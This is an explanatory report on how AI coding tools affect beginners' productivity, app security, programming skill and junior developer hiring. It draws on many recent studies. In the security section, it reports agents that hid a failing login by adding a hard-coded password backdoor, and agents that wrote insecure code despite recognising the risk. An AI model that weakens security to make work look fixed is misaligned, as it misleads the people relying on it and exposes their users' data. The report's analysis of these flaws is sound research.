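The release figures are weak evidence about beginners. To calculate a percentage change, Demirer and colleagues had to leave out anyone who hadn't published a release in the weeks before adopting a tool. The figures therefore exclude people who used an agent to finish and publish their first application, though that could be one of the biggest benefits AI offers a beginner. The results also varied by tool. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while OpenAI Codex users nearly doubled their own commits but barely increased their releases.

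Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of value in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, but total use of them in their first three months hasn't. A growing share fail to reach even a modest audience. Some may be poor, and others may need longer to find users. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies build for their own use, such as a booking system for a chain of clinics. A small feature in such software can be valuable without attracting new customers.

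Beginners' extra output creates more work for reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of 239 people, in which 77.8% said that more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Most also saw low-effort AI-written pull requests from newcomers as a source of pressure. The survey can't show how common such pull requests are, and people annoyed by them may have been more likely to answer.

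Counts of a developer's own pull requests leave out the time colleagues spend reviewing them. A junior who goes from five pull requests a week to seven raises their output by 40%, the same gain as in the Microsoft trial. If each one takes a senior colleague 45 minutes to review, the extra two take an hour and a half of that colleague's week.

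## Can AI tools replace knowing how to program?

People who can't program can now build small working applications with AI, which is often enough for a personal tool or a prototype. Building applications that hold other people's private information this way is riskier, because the worst faults don't show up in ordinary use. Relying on AI can also hinder learning. In two randomised experiments, people whose AI tool could write the code for them understood less afterwards. It is not known whether that makes them worse developers years later.

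### What people build without programming

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how a primary school teacher with no software background built a Romanian-language app for managing school trips. The teacher wrote a specification, had Google's tool generate the app, tested it and had the tool fix the bugs. The tool made significant mistakes, but the teacher needed no expert help. Other beginners may find it harder, because this teacher had just finished a course on Google's AI tools and co-wrote the study.

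Evidence from a larger dataset also looks encouraging. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its agent, Claude Code. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation got what they wanted about as often as software engineers did. But they chose their own tasks, and an accountant's spreadsheet script may be much easier than an engineer's change to a payment system. Success in one session also doesn't show that the software still works a month later. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in the result.

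Results were worse when everyone had the same tasks. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) asked 100 university students in Zurich to build small web applications by describing them to an AI, without seeing the code. The researchers had built the sample applications with the same tool, so it was able to produce every feature. A grader scored each feature on a four-point scale from "not acceptable" to "exceeds expectations". The average was 0.45 out of 1, which is between "below expectations" and "meets expectations" if the four grades are evenly spaced.

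Scores on a computer science test explained about 15% of the variation in these results, and scores on a writing test about 8%. After the researchers adjusted for general reasoning, the link with computer science weakened but remained, while the link with writing was no longer statistically significant. Students who used AI more often in daily life did slightly worse, which surprised the researchers.

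All 100 students had taken an introductory computer science course, so non-programmers might have done worse. But the students used a model from May 2025, and today's agents would almost certainly produce better applications. It is unclear whether knowing computer science would still make as much difference.

People without training seem to get stuck on debugging. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a study of livestreamed coding in which one user pasted 31 error messages in a row into the AI. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reviewed online accounts and found that 64% described quick success, while 11% described code that broke down or an abandoned project. People are probably more eager to write about their successes, so the true failure rate could be higher.

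### Faults behind a working screen

An application can also fail without an error message. For *FlowCheck* (2026), Vir, Chilton and colleagues had three AI systems each build four web applications, then add features and reorganise the code. They checked the results against expectations they had written beforehand and found 23 distinct faults that produced no error message. Every system and every application had at least one.

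In the image galleries, all three systems recorded a user's favourites by their position on the page, so the favourites could be different pictures after a reload. In the scheduling applications, a rule that each speaker could have only one slot disappeared when a later request let several speakers share a slot. A careful user who remembers the original rule could catch either fault without reading any code. Security faults are harder to catch, because a user has to do something that the application doesn't prompt them to do.

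### One patient reading another's notes

Suppose a physiotherapist who can't program asks an AI agent for a website where patients log in and read their treatment notes. The physiotherapist tests it with two invented patients, Ana and Ben. Each sees only their own notes, and a visitor who hasn't logged in sees none, so the site looks finished.

When Ana clicks on a note, the browser requests an address ending in "/notes/118". The server checks that the visitor has logged in, finds note 118 and sends it. Note 119 is Ben's. If Ana changes 118 to 119 in the address bar, the server again checks only that she has logged in, then sends her Ben's note.

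| Visitor | Note requested | What the server does | What it should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not logged in | 118, about Ana | Refuses | Refuse |
| Ana | 118, about Ana | Sends the note | Send the note |
| Ana | 119, about Ben | Sends the note | Refuse |

The physiotherapist could click every button on the site without finding the fault, because Ana's pages contain no link to Ben's notes.

Understanding authorisation, which means deciding what a particular user may see or do, reveals the flaw. Authentication means establishing who the user is. The site authenticates Ana correctly but never checks whether she may read note 119. It also helps to know that visitors control their own browsers and can send the server any request they like, so hiding a link doesn't stop them from requesting the page.

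To fix the fault, the developer should make the server look for "note 119 belonging to the logged-in patient" instead of "note 119", so that it finds nothing when Ana requests Ben's note. The developer can test this by logging in as Ana, requesting Ben's note and checking that the server refuses, then doing the same for editing, deleting and downloading. Replacing the numbers with long random codes would make the web address of Ben's note hard to guess, but any logged-in patient who obtained the link could still open the note.

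The senior colleague who reviewed the dental clinics' cancellation feature found the same kind of flaw, but the physiotherapist has no such colleague. Someone could learn the idea in an afternoon, without studying algorithms or operating systems, but they would first have to know it existed.

### How common these flaws are

Flaws like this are common in applications that are already online. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, and audited 200 that were open to the public. AI auditors looked for flaws, and two researchers had to agree that each was exploitable. They confirmed 1,186 flaws and rated about two-thirds of them high or critical in severity. Of the audited applications, 91% had at least one flaw.

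The largest category was broken access control, which affected 64% of the applications and includes the fault on the physiotherapist's site. One healthcare platform exposed a large amount of customer information this way. Deng and colleagues also cite an official vulnerability record from 2025 about sites built with Lovable, a service that generates applications from descriptions. Some of the sites' databases lacked adequate rules about which records each visitor could read, so strangers could read users' data without logging in.

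The audit doesn't show that AI made these applications less secure, because it didn't compare them with similar applications written by people. Beginners who write their own code make the same mistakes. Professional developers trying out an idea may also have built some of the applications.

The mix of flaws also depends on what researchers count. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) confirmed 75 flaws in AI-built applications, of which 11 were broken access control and 13 were high or critical in severity. Most of the rest were poor security settings, some of which came from the researchers' test setup.

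More than half of the flaws Deng and colleagues found arose because nobody had asked for a necessary protection and the agent hadn't added it. Another 8% appeared when an agent removed a visible error by weakening security. In one case, a login system wasn't working, so the agent added a second way to log in with a fixed username and password. Someone who judged the application only by using it would think the agent had fixed the problem.

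### Better agents, automatic tests and AI review

To find out what would prevent such flaws, Deng and colleagues recreated 70 of the situations in which an agent had introduced one. They gave the same tasks to newer agents under eight conditions, three times each, and checked whether the flaw came back.

| Condition | Runs in which the flaw came back |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-range model with a short, non-expert request | 25.7% |
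| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has extra security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request tells the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |

Adding a few words about production to the request more than halved the failures, and a non-programmer can easily do this. Moving from the mid-range model to the stronger one made no difference. Detailed technical requests led to many more failures, apparently because the agents followed them literally and used less judgement. In about a fifth of the failures, the agent recognised the risk but produced the insecure code anyway.

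The researchers chose situations in which an earlier agent had already failed, and they counted only the return of the original flaw, not any new ones, so these percentages aren't general failure rates. They also tested one measure at a time, and a combination might work better. If companies built the security instructions into their agents, users would get much of the benefit without knowing about the problem.

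Automatic tests help only if someone knows what the right behaviour is. Vir and colleagues explain that when tools generate tests from existing code, the tests tend to confirm what the code already does. On the physiotherapist's site, such a test might check that a logged-in visitor can open note 119, and the faulty code would pass.

AI code review finds many faults but misses some. Vir and colleagues planted 30 faults in four applications, and the best AI model, with the best prompt, found 26. Their own tool, FlowCheck, found all 30. It lets users state rules by clicking on parts of the application, such as "this button must change the saved total", and then checks the code against them. But the planted faults were all of a kind that FlowCheck's rules can express, and the rules could fully express only 11 of the 23 faults that arose naturally.

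With better agents, the physiotherapist probably won't need to know how to write an authorisation check, and agents may soon add one every time in common cases. But they can't work out every rule, such as whether a parent should be able to read a young child's notes but not a teenager's, or whether a colleague covering for a week should see only that week's patients. Someone who understands the clinic has to make those decisions, tell the agent, and then test the rules by trying to break them. That person needs to understand what authorisation is, but doesn't need to know how to program. This fits Anthropic's finding that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

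### Learning a library with and without AI

Whether AI weakens the skills of people who do want to program is a separate question. In the best-known experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half could use an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. The others had only the instructions and web search.

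Participants had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The group that had AI for the tasks averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group that didn't, according to InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The gap was widest on questions about debugging.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some people spent much of their time talking to the assistant, up to 11 minutes. However, everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

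The people without AI also ran into more errors, typically three compared with one. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them meant learning the material that the quiz covered. Shen and Tamkin think this partly explains the gap. That seems likely, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
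| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

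The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, so asking for explanations may protect learning. But people chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable to begin with. The groups are also tiny, so the 86% in particular means very little.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions whether the experiment proves that AI makes people slower and less able, as some readers assumed. It doesn't prove this, because it measured what people remembered about one library, Trio, after about an hour, and the researchers had told them to work as fast as they could. Someone who needed Trio for their job the following week would have had more reason to learn it.

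At least 28 of the 52 participants had been coding for seven years or more, and only four had one to three years' experience. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, but four people are too few to show how AI affects someone who is learning to program.

### Agents and programming courses

The assistant in that experiment only answered questions in a chat window. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that edits code directly. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to use either the agent or a restricted chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, and asked them to build a game similar to noughts and crosses.

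Students who used the agent built more accurate games in less time than those who used the chatbot. Among agent users, those who knew little about web development did as well as those who knew a lot. But the agent group scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, which would put the average agent user below roughly four-fifths of the chatbot users.

The students then had to add features to their games without the agent. Those who had used it did at least as well as the others because they started from better code. Balepur and colleagues calculate that the agent users would have done worse if both groups had started from equally accurate code. That calculation is shaky because the agent caused the difference in starting code. In practice, the agent users' weaker understanding hadn't yet hurt their results, though it might have in a larger program.

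Trials with real beginners have been more reassuring. In a 2023 trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned Python over ten sessions, some with an AI code generator. Those with AI completed more tasks and did no worse on later tasks without it, according to *Knowledge Markers* (2026). The same paper describes a study that compared a general chatbot, an AI tutor that gave advice but not solutions, and no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise and felt less frustrated than the group without AI, but they didn't learn more.

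AI tutoring has produced clearer gains in other subjects. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering. Students who used AI with a structured guide to prompting scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI than those who had only lecture slides. Students who used AI without the guide gained almost nothing.

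That suggests courses should teach students how to use AI for learning. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a randomised trial in an introductory computer science course, found that a short lesson led students to write prompts better suited to learning. This is promising, but writing better prompts doesn't necessarily make students better programmers.

*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes another introductory course, which allowed AI but interviewed students about the code they submitted. Exam scores didn't change significantly from the two earlier terms. The interviews may have prevented a decline, but allowing AI might not have lowered scores even without them, since students in the earlier terms could already have been using it without permission.

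Many of the other course studies are weak. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) rates several of those it includes as having a high risk of bias. At least three of the studies let students use AI in the exam, so they measured what students could do with the tool rather than what they had learned.

Some students doubt their own skills. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students after they had built applications with AI agents. About 55% didn't believe they could debug an error without help, and 52% didn't believe they could write tests. But many of them had only a few years' experience and might have said the same if they had never used AI.

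### When junior developers trust AI output

Junior developers face the same problem with more at stake. For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, who said their decision to use AI depends mainly on whether they can check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do."

They generally used AI for web pages, simple database operations and tests, and made decisions about business rules and the overall design themselves. One instead let AI write a business rule for a financial project without understanding it. The client noticed the mistake, and the team had to undo the change.

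This is a sensible policy, but the interviews can't show how consistently junior developers follow it. Bastos and Ribeiro found their interviewees through personal contacts and LinkedIn, and 11 of the 13 were men. They also relied on self-reports. Nearly everyone thought AI makes developers dependent, but almost all denied that it had happened to them. Many also said that AI let them finish work in languages they hadn't mastered, which seems to conflict with using it only for things they can check.

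The policy has a deeper problem, which Bastos and Ribeiro call the "formative paradox". Developers need judgement to check AI's code, and they have traditionally gained that judgement by writing and fixing code themselves. One interviewee said that they forget what they learn from AI much more easily than what they learn from making a mistake and searching for the answer.

### Long-run ability, and skills nobody needs

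No published study appears to have followed beginners for several years to see how AI affected their ability. The experiments described here tested people within hours or, at most, a school term. The gap in quiz scores that Shen and Tamkin found might disappear within a month as both groups forgot the details of Trio, or it might grow if developers learned dozens of tools the same way. AI could help in the long run if it let people try more kinds of work and they asked for explanations as they went. A useful study would vary new developers' access to AI for a year or two, then test them with and without it.

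Some people doubt that the loss would matter. One of the students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment asked, "What's the point of learning all this" when AI can build it. Few developers can read the machine code their programs become, and hardly anyone thinks they should, because compilers translate reliably. If developers always have an agent at work, a quiz without AI tests them under conditions they don't face on the job.

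AI tools can replace some programming skills. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because AI or a web search can easily correct syntax mistakes, and they expect remembering syntax to matter less in future. A beginner loses very little by never memorising the commands for formatting text.

Debugging is different, at least for now, because agents aren't as predictable as compilers. When Deng and colleagues ran the same task three times under the same conditions, in 22% of cases the agent's code was secure in some runs and insecure in others. Someone has to notice the insecure code, and debugging was the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Agents are improving quickly and may eventually do this checking better than most developers. Until they do, a beginner who hasn't learned to debug risks serious harm from faults they can't find.

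## How far have entry-level software jobs fallen?

American companies hire far fewer junior developers than they did in 2022, partly because an unusual boom ended. Advertisements for software jobs at all levels fell by almost three-quarters between the 2022 peak and May 2025. They have since partly recovered, at first mostly in senior jobs. Payroll records show that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen sharply since late 2022, while the number of older developers has grown. None of these figures tracks bootcamp graduates, who are about 31 on average.

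### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job advertisements | Openings that employers post online | Jobs that go to interns or through personal contacts, and whether anyone got the job |
| Hires | People who start work for a new employer | How many people left |
| People employed | Everyone on the payroll on a given date | Firms outside the sample |
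| Graduate unemployment | Recent graduates who want a job and have none | Graduates in jobs unrelated to their degree, and people without the degree |

These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company has 40 developers aged 22 to 25, spread evenly across those ages. About ten turn 26 each year, so even if nobody leaves, the company has to hire ten more in that age group to keep the number at 40. If it hires only eight, the number drops to 38, although the company has dismissed no one and is still advertising jobs.

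In *A Tale of Two Job Markets*, Haldar calls job advertisements a leading indicator and employment a lagging one, and suggests that the worst may be over for juniors. That would follow only if enough of the new advertisements are for junior jobs and lead to hires.

### Job advertisements since the 2022 peak

Many press and vendor charts of software vacancies use the same daily index from the job site Indeed, which sets 1 February 2020 at 100. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes it on FRED as *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*. Boot.dev's *Learning to Code in 2026* (2026) gives the index's peak, low and latest readings.

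| Date | Index | Compared with February 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 peak | 233.8 | +134% |
| 7 February 2025 | 66.0 | −34% |
| 17 May 2025 | 61.1 | −39% |
| 5 December 2025 | 67.4 | −33% |
| 1 May 2026 | 72.1 | −28% |
| October 2026 average | 79.4 | −21% |
| Mid-November 2026 | 81.6 | −18% |

The latest reading is 65% below the peak, 18% below the level before the pandemic and 33% above the low. Boot.dev, which sells programming courses and acknowledges its interest in good news, leads with the 33% rise. It argues that 2021 is a poor baseline because companies were then hiring people who had spent eight weeks learning React. That seems right, and February 2020 is a fairer baseline. Software has still done much worse than the rest of the economy. In October, advertisements for all jobs were about 4% above their February 2020 level.

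Job advertisements rose and then fell more in software than in other fields. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025) reports that software advertisements in February 2025 were 34% below their level five years earlier, while marketing was down 19%, sales 8% and banking and finance 7%.

The decline began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and most of the recovery has come in 2026. According to FRED, the index had regained about six points by early December 2025 and has risen another 14 since.

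Senior jobs led the first part of the recovery. They accounted for 71% of the increase in software job advertisements between May 2025 and May 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm. Junior and mid-level jobs together made up the other 29%, so junior advertisements may have risen a little or continued to fall. Jobs with AI in the title, some of them also senior, accounted for 37% of the increase.

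For example, if 60% of the advertisements in May 2025 were for jobs below senior level, advertisements for those jobs would have risen by about 9% over the following year, and advertisements for senior jobs by about 32%. This breakdown ends in May 2026. Nearly half of the recovery has come since then, and the later advertisements could have a different mix of senior and less senior jobs.

Junior jobs had already fallen further than senior ones before the recovery. In July 2025, advertisements for technology jobs with standard and junior titles were 34% below their pre-pandemic level, compared with 19% for senior and manager titles, according to Indeed's *Tech Talent Report 2025 US* (2025). But a standard title such as "software engineer" can cover someone with five years' experience, so the fall for juniors alone could be larger or smaller than 34%.

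Entry-level and junior jobs made up 14.3% of software engineer advertisements between March and May 2026, according to an analysis by the data company Skillenai, reported by CPA Practice Advisor. Without the same figure for 2022, this can't show whether the share has fallen.

Technology companies don't seem to be driving the recovery. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) covers more than 9,000 of them worldwide. Their openings for engineers grew 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, and there were fewer openings in November than in March. Indeed's index covers American employers of every kind, so banks, manufacturers and smaller businesses may account for more of its rise. The two sources also cover different countries and job titles, which could explain some of the gap.

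Software's share of all job advertisements has been rising in most of the large, developed economies that Indeed Hiring Lab analysed, but not in Germany or France. A rising share can exaggerate a recovery. In the United States, software advertisements rose almost 15% between late February 2025 and mid-2026, but their share rose about 24% because the total number of advertisements fell 7%.

Poleg points out in *Software development job postings vs. all jobs* that the index also doesn't measure how many jobs exist or how many vacancies employers fill in other ways.

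### Fewer hires than openings suggest

Hiring has been weaker than job advertising. According to Rachitsky, American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, compared with 239,000 at the 2022 peak, and the number has dropped every year since 2022. Between January 2024 and late 2026, openings for engineers rose 44% while hires fell 17%, although the openings are worldwide and the hires are only in the United States.

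Rachitsky infers that good engineers are getting harder to find. Companies may also be slower to choose someone, or less serious about filling some of the jobs they advertise. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites research by Wiles and Horton suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they are less intent on filling.

LinkedIn measures hiring by tracking members who report a new employer. According to its figures, which Boot.dev reproduces, companies hired software engineers at about double the 2016 average rate in late 2021. By December 2025, the rate was 7% below the 2016 average for all software engineers and 22% below it for entry-level ones.

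Most of the drop since the boom therefore affected developers in general. Entry-level hiring has still done about 16% worse than software hiring as a whole since 2016 (0.78 compared with 0.93). The gap between beginners and experienced developers is wider than that, because the overall rate includes entry-level hires. The overall rate was also rising by the end of 2025, while the entry-level rate was not.

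The fall looks steeper at the largest companies. The investment firm SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) estimates that large technology companies hire 25% fewer people than in 2019. IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard*, which also cites SignalFire's data, reports that their hiring of new graduates has fallen 65% since 2019. If both figures cover the same companies and dates, new graduates' share of hires has more than halved. But these companies employ only some of the country's developers, and the figures for new graduates aren't limited to software jobs.

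### Young workers in the payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* is the best-known study of young people's employment in jobs that AI may affect. Its August 2026 revision uses records from the payroll company ADP and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that customers joining or leaving ADP would not be counted as changes in employment.

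Researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do. They then tracked employment among workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. By June 2026, it had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed groups, which include software developers, accountants and customer service staff, and risen about 10% in the other three.

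The study's main figure combines those two changes:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

For every 1,000 young people in the more exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 890 in June 2026, a fall of 11%. If their numbers had grown as fast as those in less exposed jobs, there would have been 1,100. The actual number was 210 lower, or 19% below that level.

Older workers had no comparable shortfall. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

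The shortfall among young workers has grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16% as their main result, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they can't be compared directly with the 19%.

Reduced hiring explains the gap better than dismissals do. Young workers became less likely to leave their employers after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, but the difference in hiring rates between the two groups widened. Base pay has changed much less than employment. Young developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' for a while, perhaps because firms mainly cut back on hiring lower-paid engineers.

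The 19% is not specific to software developers, and the divergence remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations. They track developers separately, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates that series on a public dashboard. In July 2026, the lab described large declines among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older ones.

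Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that young developers' employment fell 20% and that software job advertisements rose 15%. The 15% figure matches Indeed's analysis. The 20% figure seems to come from Stanford's AI Index 2026, which, according to Haldar, cites an earlier version of the payroll study. The 20% figure is therefore probably not independent of that study, and it may be out of date.

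### Smaller gaps in other data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole divergence. Their estimates shrink when they account for education. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. In a second sample of firms, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

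It isn't clear which estimate is better. If something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjusted estimate is more accurate. If AI mostly affects the kind of work graduates do, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

Some of the divergence also predates ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain and were roughly complete by November 2022. The remaining 17 points took relative employment below its starting level.

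National surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 2.2 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, a decline that could be due to chance. In the payroll data, it fell 13.2 points over the same period. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may account for some of the difference.

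The two sources agree much more closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in the payroll data. These industries employ many developers, so the survey is stronger evidence of a fall in jobs like theirs than of a fall across the economy.

The payroll sample has other weaknesses. It includes very few firms with fewer than ten employees, so it could miss young developers who went to small start-ups instead. Job titles are also missing for about 30% of workers, and the researchers filled in what they could from the same person's other records. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell 12% with those additions and 8% without them, so the 19% figure is less precise than it looks.

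In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up. They say this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused and how well the pattern applies to the wider economy.

### Unemployment among computing graduates

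About 7.1% of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates in the United States are unemployed, according to the Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026). Graduates in philosophy, art history and ethnic studies have higher employment rates.

An unemployment rate of 7.1% is a poor result for a degree that recently led to job offers before some students had applied. Graduates working in cafés count as employed, so the rate doesn't show how many became developers. Unemployment can also rise without any loss of jobs. If 100 graduates compete for 95 jobs one year and 110 compete for 95 jobs a few years later, unemployment rises from 5% to about 14%. The Associated Press attributes part of the 7.1% to the huge numbers who enrolled during the coding boom.

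Young people in general have also had trouble finding work. CBS News reports that unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 was 6.4% in March 2026, compared with 4.3% for all workers, and that hiring for entry-level jobs in all fields fell 6% in a year. The 6.4% includes people without degrees, who usually have more trouble finding work, so it makes the 7.1% look better than it is. The rate for all recent graduates would be a fairer comparison. These figures cover only the United States, and Indeed's international data on job advertisements don't measure how graduates elsewhere are doing.

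### A first developer job at 31

Age is a reasonable way to identify junior developers who went straight from university to work, but a poor way to identify those who changed careers. In the survey of bootcamp graduates described earlier, the average respondent was 31 and had about seven years of work experience. In the payroll data, that person would be in the group aged 31 to 34, most of whom probably aren't in their first developer job.

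Suppose firms employ 1,000 developers aged 31 to 34, including 50 career changers in their first developer job. If the firms cut the number of beginners to 25 and increase the number of experienced developers by 4%, from 950 to 988, the total rises to 1,013. A chart for this age group would show slight growth even though half of the first jobs had disappeared.

For this reason, little can be inferred about bootcamp graduates from the lack of a clear shortfall among people in their thirties. Across all occupations, employment of people aged 31 to 34 in the most exposed fifth fell only 1.4 points relative to the least exposed fifth, with a standard error of 3 points. The modest declines the dashboard shows for developers just above 25 could include a severe loss of first jobs or none at all.

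Researchers can measure seniority by the job instead of the person's age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list this choice of measure as one possible reason why their conclusion about remote work differs from that of Lambert and Schindler, who used seniority codes for each role.

LinkedIn's entry-level hiring rate is probably a better guide to bootcamp graduates' prospects than the payroll series, provided that LinkedIn defines entry-level by the job and not by age or education. It should then count a 31-year-old's first developer job the same way as a 22-year-old's. But the rate combines people with and without computer science degrees. If employers with fewer junior jobs now prefer applicants with the degree, hiring of bootcamp graduates could have fallen much further than the average. The unemployment figure for computing graduates leaves out nearly all bootcamp graduates, because most of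 them have degrees in other subjects.

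## How much of the fall did AI cause?

AI probably caused part of the fall in junior developer hiring, but didn't start it. Technical hiring at large companies began to drop in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The best causal study so far attributes 10% to 51% of the decline in technical hiring at such companies to GitHub Copilot, depending on the assumptions, and suggests that junior coding jobs suffered most. Its data end in June 2025, before many companies used coding agents, so there is no comparable estimate for the tools of late 2026.

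### Six explanations

Critics of the payroll findings described earlier have blamed the fall on interest rates, overhiring by technology companies, remote work and distortions from the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). Other possible causes are American tax rules, a surge of computing graduates and offshoring. Most of these would reduce hiring at different times and for different groups of workers.

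| Explanation | When hiring should fall | Where it should fall most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher interest rates | From March 2022, easing some time after rates peak | Industries that depend on borrowing or investors' money, at every level of seniority |
| Correction of pandemic hiring | From 2022, until staff numbers return to normal | Companies that hired most in 2021 |
| US tax rules | From 2022 to mid-2025 | American employers, for developers of every age |
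| More graduates | Hiring shouldn't fall, but graduate unemployment should rise | New computing graduates |
| Offshoring | Gradually, as remote work spreads | Jobs in the home country, with a matching rise abroad |
| AI | From about 2023, with larger falls as the tools improve | Junior jobs made up mostly of coding, at companies that use AI |

The tax explanation concerns how American companies deduct the cost of developing software, which is mostly developers' pay. Until 2022, they could deduct it in the year they spent it. They then had to spread the deduction over five years, or 15 for work done abroad, so a company that only broke even could still owe tax. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025. Software job advertisements had reached their low two months earlier, and the recovery since then fits this explanation but also fits others. The rule can't explain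 falls in other countries, such as the decline in early-career software jobs that *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found in Denmark.

A surge of graduates can help explain why more of them are unemployed, but not why American companies now hire fewer than half as many software engineers as at the 2022 peak, since more applicants should make hiring easier.

The effects of interest rates and the correction of pandemic hiring are hard to separate, because cheap borrowing helped pay for the hiring spree. The timing of the decline fits both. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) tracked hiring at 5,414 large firms that used GitHub. Monthly technical hiring rose from 2.5% of technical staff to 3.0% during 2021, then began falling in March 2022, the month the US Federal Reserve started raising rates. Even among firms that never bought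 Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell by a third between January 2022 and December 2024, from 2.7% to 1.8%. Some of those firms' developers may have used other AI tools, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the decline had causes other than AI.

### The dispute over interest rates

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) makes the fullest case that interest rates caused the fall. It analysed more than 238 million American job advertisements and found that those for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. Almost half of the fall in employment that an earlier version of the payroll study reported for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. For AI to have caused this, companies would have had to reorganise work around an unreliable chatbot within about seven months of ChatGPT's release. OpenAI didn't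 offer a version of ChatGPT with security guarantees for businesses until August 2023.

This argument is somewhat weaker for software than for other work, because developers got useful AI tools earlier. Individuals could buy Copilot from June 2022, but job advertisements had already peaked by then. Both economists work for Google, which sells AI and presumably doesn't want it blamed for lost jobs, although anyone can check the dates they rely on.

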